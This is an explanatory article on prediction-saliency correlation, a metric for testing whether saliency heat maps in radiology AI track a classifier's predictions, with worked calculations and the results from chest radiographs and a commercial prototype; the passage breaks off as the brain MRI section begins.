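# Prediction-saliency correlation: testing whether saliency maps follow a model's output in medical imaging

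## What is a saliency map, and what would it mean for one to follow the model's output?

Prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) scores the heat maps that software lays over medical images to explain an image classifier's output. It measures whether the heat map changes when the classifier's prediction changes, and whether it stays the same when the prediction does. The score comes from radiology. Zhang, Chao and colleagues used it in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (online November 2023) to check seven common kinds of heat map on chest radiographs and brain MRI.

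Suppose a patient has atelectasis, a collapse of part of a lung, and a hospital feeds the chest radiograph to a convolutional neural network trained as a classifier. The network runs the pixels through many layers of small learned filters and outputs a number, say 0.7, as the probability that atelectasis is present. That number is weak evidence on its own because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, such outputs usually do not match the true probability of disease and come without a confidence interval. Many products therefore add a saliency map, a heat map that scores each pixel by its importance to the prediction and shows the highest-scoring pixels in the warmest colours. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, call it the most widely used explanation method in radiology. Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024), in *A Survey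 on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, list uses that range from breast masses on mammograms to elbow fractures in children.

According to Zhang and colleagues, radiologists often review saliency maps when deciding whether to accept or reject a finding. A patch of colour over the lower left lung can make a reader more likely to accept a false alarm, and a patch over the shoulder can lead them to reject a correct finding. Either decision makes sense only if the colours are related to how the network arrived at 0.7.

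### How the seven methods build a map

Nearly all of the methods discussed here use the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient is how fast the network's score for atelectasis would rise or fall if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Software can compute it for every pixel at once through backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the score to the image. Engineers use the same procedure to train networks.

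Vanilla backpropagation builds the map directly from the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates this with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any one image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient. For a greyscale image the map is therefore $M_{ij} = |\partial S / \partial I_{ij}|$, where $S$ is the score and $I_{ij}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. Bhati and colleagues note a drawback of this map, which is that it does not separate pixels that count towards atelectasis from pixels that count against it.

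Vanilla backpropagation times image multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of what setting the input to zero would do to the output. The resulting map looks sharper, partly because, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad*, an edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradients have none. They also warn that a pixel with the value zero always gets zero saliency. Air-filled lung is dark on a radiograph, so if the software codes black as zero, the multiplication gives much of the lung little weight in the map.

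Gradients also fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero even though $x$ accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

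$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The pixel scores then sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the real image and the output for the baseline.

SmoothGrad aims to reduce noise in saliency maps. Smilkov and colleagues showed that the gradient at a single pixel can vary widely between two images that look the same to a person and that the network classifies the same way. They therefore make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, and average the copies' saliency maps. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

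XRAI scores regions instead of single pixels. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) found that integrated gradients can give an important pixel a score of zero, while sums over larger regions are more reliable. Their method divides the image into overlapping segments at six scales and computes integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline, because a black baseline alone assigns black pixels no attribution. It then adds segments one at a time, starting with the one that has the most attribution per unit area, and ranks the regions in the order they were added.

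Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the image one learned pattern appears. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the score over each grid $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero: $L = \mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. In two of the standard networks the paper uses, the resulting map is only 14 by 14 cells, so it looks like a soft blob when stretched over the image.

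Guided Grad-CAM sharpens Grad-CAM's coarse map by multiplying it, pixel by pixel, with a map from guided backpropagation. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, a backward pass that also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU in the network. Guided backpropagation alone shows fine detail, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph were nearly identical, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal each time.

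All seven methods depend on gradients of the network's score, XRAI reuses integrated gradients, and guided Grad-CAM reuses Grad-CAM. Agreement between two of the maps is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Display choices also affect how a map looks. Smilkov and colleagues report that how numbers are mapped to colours can strongly affect the impression a map makes, and that without a cap on extreme values, a few pixels can leave the rest almost black.

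### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map can be judged on its plausibility or its faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In radiology, a plausible map highlights the area an expert would have pointed to.

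Suppose a program highlights the base of the left lung on every radiograph it receives. For a patient whose left lower lobe has collapsed, the map looks plausible because it highlights the area a radiologist would examine. If the image is then altered so that the network's output falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the highlight stays the same. Because the map doesn't depend on what the network computes, it carries no information about the network, and a radiologist who takes it as support for the finding is relying on a coincidence.

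A saliency map can also be faithful but implausible. Durak and colleagues describe classifiers that detected pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung) by relying on the chest drains used to treat it. Such a classifier can appear highly accurate but fail on patients without a drain. A map that highlighted the drain would be implausible but faithful, and very useful because it would expose the shortcut. In their view, a plausible but unfaithful map is arguably more worrying, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking.

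Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing the map with an expert's outline of the lesion does not test faithfulness either, since the outline shows what the model *should* have used. Bhati and colleagues mention a study in which Grad-CAM highlighted the same eye regions that experts use to spot blinks in recordings of the brain's magnetic field, but this is evidence only of plausibility.

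An explanation can also help people do better work without showing how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the better-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the classifier decided.

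Radiology research has mostly not formally measured the quality of its explanations. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology from January 2016 to January 2021. Of these, 179 included some method of explanation, and one formally measured the explanation's quality.

### Sensitivity, robustness and dynamic consistency

Even if nobody can inspect faithfulness directly, researchers can test for something it should imply. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many such tests assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them similarly. An explanation is meant to represent that reasoning, so explanations should be similar when the decisions are similar and different when the decisions differ.

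Zhang and colleagues set two conditions for a trustworthy saliency map. The first, sensitivity, requires the map to change accordingly when a change to the image substantially alters the prediction. The second, robustness, requires the map to stay the same when a random change to the image affects neither its content nor the prediction. They call the two together dynamic consistency, meaning that the map should continue to agree with the prediction as the prediction changes.

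A map can easily satisfy either condition alone. The painted patch over the left lung is perfectly robust because it never moves, but it has no sensitivity. A map of fresh random noise for every image would always change when the prediction changed, and would have no robustness. Requiring both conditions rules out both maps. PSC combines the two conditions in one measure, the correlation between the size of the change in the prediction and the size of the change in the map. It is calculated over many pairs of images, each consisting of an original and a copy with a perturbation, a change to the pixel values that is usually too small to see.

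A map could meet both conditions and still highlight the wrong pixels. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such tests better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, because a few bad cases are enough to disprove it, while proving it would require testing a very large number of inputs or even all of them.

"Sensitivity" has other meanings elsewhere. For a diagnostic test, it is the share of diseased patients whom the test detects, which is unrelated to the meaning here. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the property that a feature must get a non-zero score if it alone makes the difference between two predictions. Smilkov and colleagues call gradient-based heat maps in general "sensitivity maps". Earlier versions of the PSC work called sensitivity "relevance" and robustness "resistance".

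### AUC and SSIM

Alongside PSC, Zhang and colleagues report two more familiar measures, one for predictions and one for maps.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a classifier ranks patients. For atelectasis, it is the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen radiograph with the condition than to a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 1 means that it always does, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means that it ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. A large difference in AUC between the original and the perturbed images shows that the predictions have changed. A small difference is weaker evidence that they have stayed the same, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, which can stay the same while the probabilities themselves change. AUC also describes a whole set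 of images, so it does not show how the prediction for any single image has changed.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern, and averages the results. Identical images score 1, and a score near 0 means the images have little structure in common. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the saliency maps from before and after a perturbation. Many heat maps are dark over most of their area, and two such maps can score high because their dark areas match, even when their bright spots are in different places, so it helps to look at the maps as well as the score.

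Maps that lack sensitivity, like the painted patch, would likely show a high SSIM even when the AUC falls steeply. If the AUC holds steady but the SSIM is low, the maps more likely lack robustness.

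## How is prediction-saliency correlation computed?

Unlike AUC and SSIM, PSC pairs the change in each image's prediction with the change in its map. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on $N$ test images. For each image $x_i$, record the prediction $p_i$ and the saliency map $m_i$.
2. Make a slightly altered copy of each image, $x_i'$.
3. Run the classifier on the copies, and record the new predictions $p_i'$ and the new maps $m_i'$.
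4. For each pair, measure how far the prediction moved and how far the map moved, both with the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of changes.

Zhang and colleagues compute PSC for five findings on chest radiographs: atelectasis, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air), edema (excess fluid in the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A saliency method's overall score is its average PSC over the five findings. The test set has 202 frontal radiographs, so each finding has at most 202 pairs.

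The main text of the journal paper defines PSC in words and gives the mathematics in a supplement. The formulas below are reconstructed from that wording, and some details are uncertain.

### The change in a prediction

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. It builds on an older quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

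This compares the two distributions outcome by outcome and gives most weight to the outcomes that $P$ makes likely. It has two drawbacks here. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the answer, and the answer is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to something that $P$ allows. Saliency maps often contain pixels with a score of exactly zero, so the second drawback would come up all the time. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

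$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

With logarithms in base two, the result is in bits. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The main text does not give a base, but using another would only multiply every change by the same constant, which would not affect the correlation in step 5.

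For a single finding the distribution has only two outcomes, present and absent, so the prediction change for image $i$ is

$$d_i = \mathrm{JSD}\big((p_i,\, 1 - p_i),\ (p_i',\, 1 - p_i')\big)$$

For one radiograph in the study that shows atelectasis, the network gave the condition a probability of 67.1% before the alteration and 2% afterwards. The two distributions are therefore (0.671, 0.329) and (0.02, 0.98), and their average is (0.3455, 0.6545). The first distribution diverges from the average by about 0.316 bits and the second by about 0.489 bits. The prediction change is the mean of these two divergences, about 0.40 bits.

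The divergence gives more weight to changes near certainty. A fall from 12% to 2% is a change of about 0.031 bits, over four times as much as a fall from 55% to 45%, which is only about 0.007 bits. Both falls cover ten percentage points, and the second would reverse the answer of any program that reports a finding above 50%. A rise from 2% to 98% is about 0.86 bits. The divergence also ignores direction, so a rise from 2% to 12% counts as much as a fall from 12% to 2%.

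### The change in a map

A saliency map is not a probability distribution, but it can be turned into one. The obvious way is to divide each pixel's score by the total over the whole map, so that the scores add up to 1 and each pixel holds a share of the map's saliency. If $\hat m_i$ and $\hat m_i'$ are the maps after this division, the map change is

$$s_i = \mathrm{JSD}(\hat m_i,\ \hat m_i')$$

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) also uses this method to compare networks' saliency maps with records of where people looked. It converts each map to a probability distribution and then computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence in base two.

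For example, suppose a map has four pixels, with saliency shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. After the alteration the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so a tenth of the total saliency has moved from the first pixel to the second. The average of the two maps is (0.55, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1). The old map diverges from this average by about 0.0109 bits and the new one by about 0.0102 bits. The map change is the mean of these two divergences, about 0.011 bits. The last two pixels contribute nothing because their shares stayed the same.

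The map change does not measure how far the saliency moves. If a map has one bright spot and the alteration moves it somewhere that does not overlap its old position, the change is 1 bit, whether the spot lands next to that position or in the opposite corner. A radiologist would consider the shorter move trivial. A fine-grained gradient map can have a large change when its speckles shift by a pixel or two, whereas a broad Grad-CAM blob that shifts by the same distance has a small change because it still overlaps most of its old area.

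### Correlating the two

Steps 1 to 4 produce two numbers for every pair of images, $d_i$ and $s_i$. PSC is the Pearson correlation between them:

$$\mathrm{PSC} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (d_i - \bar d)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (d_i - \bar d)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

where $\bar d$ and $\bar s$ are the averages over all $N$ pairs. The numerator grows when pairs with an above-average prediction change also have an above-average map change. The denominator scales the result so that it lies between −1 and +1.

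The table shows five invented pairs, with the map changes that two different saliency methods might give for them.

| Pair | Prediction change (bits) | Map change, method A (bits) | Map change, method B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.010 |
| **PSC** | | **0.99** | **−0.18** |

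For method A, the average prediction change is 0.21 and the average map change is 0.10. In the first pair, both changes are below average, by 0.16 and 0.08, so their product adds 0.0128 to the numerator. In the last pair, both are above average, by 0.19 and 0.09, which adds 0.0171. The products for all five pairs sum to 0.041. The squared deviations sum to 0.082 for the predictions and 0.021 for the maps, so the correlation is $0.041 / \sqrt{0.082 \times 0.021}$, or about 0.99, which means that larger changes in the prediction come with larger changes in method A's maps.

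Method B's maps change by about 0.01 bits however much the prediction changes. The numerator is slightly negative, at −0.00012, and the correlation is about −0.18. With five pairs, that is indistinguishable from zero and reflects only variation in the third decimal place of the map changes. The minus sign is therefore not evidence that the maps move the opposite way from the predictions.

Method B behaves much like the fixed patch over the left lung in the earlier example, with a little noise added. If a patch stayed exactly the same, its PSC would be undefined, because all its map changes would be zero and so would the denominator. Real maps nearly always shift slightly, and the software then returns a number close to zero.

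Pearson correlation is also unaffected by the overall size of the changes. If all of method A's map changes were a hundred times smaller, its PSC would still be 0.99, even though the changes would be too small to see. This is a good reason to report SSIM alongside PSC, since SSIM shows whether the maps look different.

PSC ranges from −1 (perfect negative correlation) through 0 (no correlation) to +1 (perfect positive correlation). Zhang and colleagues consider a PSC above 0.5 a high degree of correlation, but they don't justify that threshold in the main text. It is fairly lenient, because at a correlation of 0.5 a straight line through the points accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the map changes. At 0.25, the highest score in the study's abstract, the line accounts for about 6%.

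### Two kinds of altered image

The formula works for any set of image pairs, so the result depends on the method used to alter the images. Zhang and colleagues use two methods, one for each condition of dynamic consistency, and report a separate PSC for each. Both draw on research on adversarial attacks, which search for tiny changes to an image that cause a network to make mistakes.

The sensitivity test searches for a change to the radiograph that flips the prediction but leaves the saliency map as it was. If the network found atelectasis in the original, it should miss it in the altered copy, and if it found none, it should now report it. The researchers repeat this for every radiograph and each of the five findings. This test produced the radiograph whose probability fell from 67.1% to 2% while its maps looked much the same.

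If a saliency map followed the prediction closely, no search could flip the prediction without also changing the map. A successful search produces two images that look the same to a person and have similar maps, but get opposite answers from the network. A radiologist who relied on the map would have no warning that anything had changed.

The robustness test does the reverse. The search must keep the prediction the same while moving the map towards a pattern the researchers chose in advance, a square in the top right corner. None of the five findings would normally appear there, so a map that highlights that corner is clearly wrong, since the content of the image hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues compute SSIM twice, between the new map and the original and between the new map and the target square. The first value measures how much of the original map remains, and the second measures how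 closely the new map matches the target. A map that had turned into noise would score low on both.

This test is harder than the definition of robustness requires, because the definition concerns only *random* changes, while the search looks for the changes that do the most damage. A map could stay stable under ordinary noise and still fail, so a failure shows that someone could change the map, but not how often it would change by chance.

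The search for altered images must either preserve or change the map produced by a particular saliency method, so each of the seven methods is tested on different images, made to expose its own weaknesses. A small difference between two PSC values is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Choosing images by their effect on predictions and maps also affects the correlation itself, because it limits how much one of the two quantities can vary.

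The method assumes that the alterations are invisible. If a radiologist could see them, the altered radiograph would arguably be a different image, and a change in the network's output would be no surprise. To check this, Zhang and colleagues showed two radiologists pairs of original and altered radiographs and asked them to pick out the altered one.

### Testing a system whose internals are closed

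To find a small change that flips a prediction, the searches described above compute gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to each pixel. Computing them requires the network's architecture and learned weights, which companies that sell medical AI usually keep secret.

Zhang and colleagues tested a commercial vendor's research prototype for chest radiographs. They could feed it images and collect its predictions and maps, but they could not examine its internal workings. They therefore trained three models of their own, altered radiographs in ways that fooled those models, and gave the same altered radiographs to the prototype. This approach relies on the common observation that a change which fools one neural network often fools another trained for the same task. Using three models presumably made this more likely, because a change that fools several different networks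 is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them.

The prototype produced its own saliency maps, and the researchers displayed them in their own colours. The comparison covers atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation and pleural effusion, the four findings common to the prototype and the in-house models.

Images made using one model are less effective for testing a different model. On an in-house model, the search can keep adjusting an image until the prediction flips but the saliency map stays the same. The researchers couldn't do this on the prototype, so they had to rely on whatever effect carried over from the in-house model. If the images had barely changed the prototype's predictions, the result would have been hard to interpret, because a sound map and a useless one would both have stayed the same. But the images did lower the prototype's AUC on the four findings, while its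 maps stayed much the same.

Zhang and colleagues call PSC "model-agnostic", and the prototype helps show to what extent this is true. Steps 3 to 5 need only images, predictions and maps, so they work on any system that provides all three. Step 2, in the form used here, needs access to the internals of some network, though not necessarily the one under test. The main text reports changes in AUC and SSIM for the prototype but no PSC, so it does not demonstrate the coefficient on a closed system.

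### What the definition leaves open

Recomputing PSC from the main text alone requires several choices, some of which can change the result.

One choice is how to turn a map into a distribution. Dividing each pixel's score by the total is common, but *Challenging the Black Box* (2024), a study of saliency maps for networks used in agriculture and forestry, scales the maps to lie between 0 and 1 and treats each pixel as a separate yes-or-no variable, important or unimportant. A pixel with a score of 0.6 is then "important" with a probability of 0.6. For the four-pixel map above, this method gives about 0.017 bits summed over the pixels, compared with 0.011 when dividing by the total.

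The two versions differ more when the whole map fades. Suppose every pixel drops to half its score. Dividing by the total gives a map change of zero, because each pixel keeps the same share. The pixel-by-pixel version gives about 0.09 bits, unless both maps were first rescaled to the same maximum. It is debatable whether uniform fading should count as a change. Many display programs rescale the colours for each image, so a radiologist might never see the fading, but the total amount of saliency can carry information about the network.

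Negative scores raise a further difficulty, because a probability cannot be negative. Integrated gradients and vanilla backpropagation times image can both give a pixel a score below zero, meaning it counts against the finding. An analyst could take absolute values, set the negative scores to zero, or shift the whole map upwards. Suppose a map goes from (0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so the second pixel now counts for the finding instead of against it. With absolute values, the two maps are identical and the change is zero. If negative scores are set to zero, the change is about 0.11 bits, ten times the change in the first four-pixel example. The main text does not give the rule the study followed.

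It is also unclear which pairs go into each correlation. The study reports separate scores for sensitivity and robustness, so it does not mix the two tests. Each test covers five findings, and the wording suggests that the study computes a correlation for each finding and then averages the five. For the top sensitivity score of 0.25, Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.38, which matches the textbook interval for a correlation of 0.25 over 202 pairs. Pooling the pairs from all five findings, 1,010 in total, would have given a narrower interval of about 0.19 to 0.31. The published interval therefore fits one pair for each test image.

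An earlier version of the paper lists the results separately for each finding. In the sensitivity test, the PSC for a given network and saliency method is the same for all five findings to two decimal places, even though the AUC and SSIM values differ. Five separate correlations would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the researchers may have computed one correlation across all the findings and repeated it in each table. If so, the "average over five findings" is an average of five copies of the same number, and the score cannot show whether a map follows the network better for one finding, such as cardiomegaly, than for another, such as edema.

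These choices are unlikely to turn a PSC near zero into a high one, but they matter when comparing PSC values from different research groups. Two teams could test the same network on the same images and get different values because they handle negative scores differently.

### From preprint to journal paper

The work began with the robustness half. In December 2021, Zhang, Chao and colleagues posted the preprint *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Explainability in Medical AI*, which showed on chest radiographs that small alterations could push saliency maps towards a chosen explanation without changing the predictions. The abstract says such explanations could be irrelevant, misleading or open to manipulation, but it mentions no coefficient.

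The next version, *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2022), appeared in September 2022 at MICCAI, the main academic conference on computing with medical images. The journal paper followed in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. It came out online on 8 November 2023 and in the journal's first issue of 2024, according to *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2023), the method's entry in an online catalogue of the Radiological Society of North America.

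It is not clear which version introduced PSC. The journal paper presents it as a novel metric and describes the MICCAI paper as preliminary work. The journal paper's listed additions include "additional technical innovations", further experiments, the study with radiologists and mathematical analysis, but it does not specify whether PSC was one of the innovations. The earlier version with the finding-by-finding tables already reports PSC, under the older names for sensitivity and robustness.

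## What did the first study find in chest radiographs and brain MRI?

On chest radiographs, the maps from all seven methods followed the networks' predictions weakly at best. The highest PSC in Zhang and colleagues' main tables is 0.26. They could reverse a network's prediction by altering a radiograph slightly, while the saliency map stayed much the same. Other alterations could move the map into a corner of the image without changing the prediction. They report a similar result for brain MRI, in much less detail.

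### The images and the networks

The radiographs come from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection of 223,648 chest radiographs from 64,740 patients. Zhang and colleagues used the 191,229 frontal views. CheXpert's own test set was not public, so they used the 202 frontal images in its validation set for testing. They randomly split the other 191,027 into about 164,000 for training and 27,000 for monitoring the networks during training. The PSC values are therefore based on 202 images, although the paper's abstract describes the models as "systematically evaluated" on 191,229.

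The researchers trained two convolutional networks that are common in medical imaging, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. The number in each name is its layer count, and the two designs differ in how they pass information from earlier layers to later ones. Using both somewhat reduces the risk of a result that holds for only one design. Both networks had an average AUC of 0.88 across the five findings on the unaltered test images. An earlier version of the paper reports AUCs for each finding, ranging from 0.83 for atelectasis to 0.93 for pleural effusion.

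### Reversing the prediction

In the sensitivity test, the altered radiographs cut the average AUC from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the network and the saliency method. An AUC that low means the ranking was almost completely reversed. Yet the saliency maps hardly changed, and their average SSIM with the original maps was between 0.76 and 0.88.

Exactly reversing the network's ranking, mistakes included, would have given an AUC of about 0.12 (1 minus 0.88). The AUCs after alteration were 0.05 or lower, which suggests that the search pushed each prediction away from the *correct* answer, and the earlier version of the paper describes it that way. So where the network was already wrong, the alteration made it more confident in the wrong answer and did not flip the prediction.

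The table gives the average PSC for each method and network, in this test and in the robustness test.

| Saliency method | Sensitivity, ResNet-152 | Sensitivity, DenseNet-121 | Robustness, ResNet-152 | Robustness, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla backpropagation | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Vanilla backpropagation times image | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
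| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| XRAI | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

With 202 pairs of images, two unrelated quantities will often show a correlation of up to about 0.14 in either direction by chance. Ten of the fourteen sensitivity scores are above that, so for most methods the change in the map is probably related to the change in the prediction. But the relationship is too weak to be of much use to a radiologist.

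The table doesn't support a ranking of the methods. Differences of less than roughly 0.2 between two scores could plausibly be due to chance, and the few larger ones do not repeat from one network to the other. Integrated gradients has the lowest score on ResNet-152, at 0.04, but is within 0.01 of the highest on DenseNet-121. XRAI scores 0.12 on ResNet-152 and 0.26 on DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM is the most consistent, scoring 0.25 on both networks, but that is still a low correlation.

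The DenseNet-121 results illustrate that PSC ignores the overall size of the changes in saliency maps. Integrated-gradients maps stayed closer to the originals than those of any other method, with an SSIM of 0.88, yet their PSC was 0.25. SmoothGrad maps changed somewhat more, with an SSIM of 0.83, but their PSC was 0.02. Someone looking at the maps would probably have missed the changes in both.

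### Moving the map

In the robustness test, the average AUC stayed at 0.88 for both networks and all seven methods, but the maps changed drastically, with an SSIM between 0.32 and 0.54 relative to the original maps. In one radiograph, the predicted probability of atelectasis stayed close to its original 58.1% while all seven maps shifted towards the target square in the top right corner.

For most methods the new map closely resembled that square, with an average SSIM of 0.82 to 0.94. Guided Grad-CAM reached 0.74 on ResNet-152 and 0.89 on DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM reached only 0.65 on both networks, probably because its coarse grid cannot reproduce a shape with sharp edges. Its maps also kept the least of their original appearance, with an SSIM of 0.32, so it wasn't more robust than the other methods.

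The main text does not report how much the original maps already resembled the target, which matters because matching dark areas alone can raise the SSIM. In a related experiment with the same target, described below, some SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps scored only about 0.3 against it, so the higher scores here reflect a real shift for at least those two methods.

The PSC values in this test range from 0.01 to 0.13, and with 202 pairs, none is distinguishable from zero. They add little to the AUC and SSIM because the search held the predictions nearly constant, so there was little variation in the predictions for changes in the maps to correlate with.

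### Showing the same altered image to other methods

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a hospital could protect itself by displaying maps from several methods and trusting a finding only when they agree. They computed the other six methods' maps on the radiographs they had altered to mislead integrated gradients. They conclude that maps from several methods can be consistent even when none is faithful to the prediction.

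The detailed figures in the earlier version of the paper support that conclusion better for some methods than for others. In the sensitivity experiment, the AUC for each finding fell to 0.02 or less. The SSIM between old and new maps was mostly between 0.70 and 0.88, so the maps from the seven methods usually changed fairly little. The exception was Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, where the SSIM was about 0.6.

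The next table compares two sets of PSC values from the sensitivity test. The "own images" columns give scores for radiographs altered to mislead the method in that row, as in the previous table. The other columns give scores for the radiographs altered to mislead integrated gradients, averaged over the five findings.

| Saliency method | ResNet-152, own images | ResNet-152, integrated-gradients images | DenseNet-121, own images | DenseNet-121, integrated-gradients images |
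|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla backpropagation | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Vanilla backpropagation times image | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| XRAI | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The score rises in nine of the twelve comparisons, as expected, because the search had tried to hold only the integrated-gradients map in place and left the other maps free to change. SmoothGrad on DenseNet-121 rises from 0.02, the worst score in the study's sensitivity test, to 0.25. Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM on ResNet-152 fall, for no obvious reason. The PSC of a method therefore depends heavily on which images an evaluator uses, and the "maximum" of 0.25 in the abstract applies to images designed against each method. Even with the more favourable images, no single finding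 scores above 0.37, well short of the 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues treat as high.

In the robustness version, the alterations also worked well on vanilla backpropagation, with and without multiplication by the image, and on XRAI. Their maps moved to the top right corner along with the integrated-gradients map, with an SSIM of 0.72 to 0.90 against the target. This was almost certain to happen with XRAI because it is built from integrated gradients. The alterations were largely ineffective on SmoothGrad, whose maps scored only 0.27 on ResNet-152 and 0.34 on DenseNet-121, perhaps because it averages over many noisy copies of the image and the alterations were tuned to one exact image. Grad-CAM's results were mixed, with 0.60 on ResNet-152 and 0.28 on DenseNet-121.

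A radiologist who saw integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps side by side would therefore often have noticed a disagreement. Agreement between these two is somewhat better evidence than agreement between closely related methods such as integrated gradients and XRAI. It would protect less against deliberate tampering with an image, because SmoothGrad's maps moved readily to the corner when the search targeted SmoothGrad itself.

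### The commercial prototype

Radiographs altered to fool the three in-house models lowered the vendor prototype's average AUC by 8.6% across the four shared findings. The SSIM between the saliency maps before and after the alteration stayed above 0.88 for every finding.

This is much weaker evidence than the tests on the in-house networks. The paper does not give the prototype's starting AUC or specify whether 8.6% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If the prototype had started at 0.88, as the in-house networks did, it would have ended at about 0.80, whereas the in-house networks ended at 0.05 or below. When predictions change only a little on average, even a sound saliency map might change only a little. The paper illustrates four cases in which the predicted probability changed a lot and the map did not. These are stronger evidence than the average, but they are chosen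 examples. A PSC for the prototype would have helped.

In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues write that the commercial software's maps may be neither relevant to the output nor robust. The paper's main text describes only a sensitivity test on the prototype, so no reported result supports the remark about robustness. They also suggest that their concerns apply to commercial systems trained on very large amounts of data. That may well be right, but testing one prototype from one unnamed vendor cannot show how common the problem is among products on sale.

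### Brain MRI

To see whether the results extended beyond chest radiographs, the researchers trained a third network, ResNet-50, to classify brain tumours on a public set of 7,022 MRI images. This network chooses one of several classes for each image, whereas in the chest task a network gives a separate probability that each finding is present.

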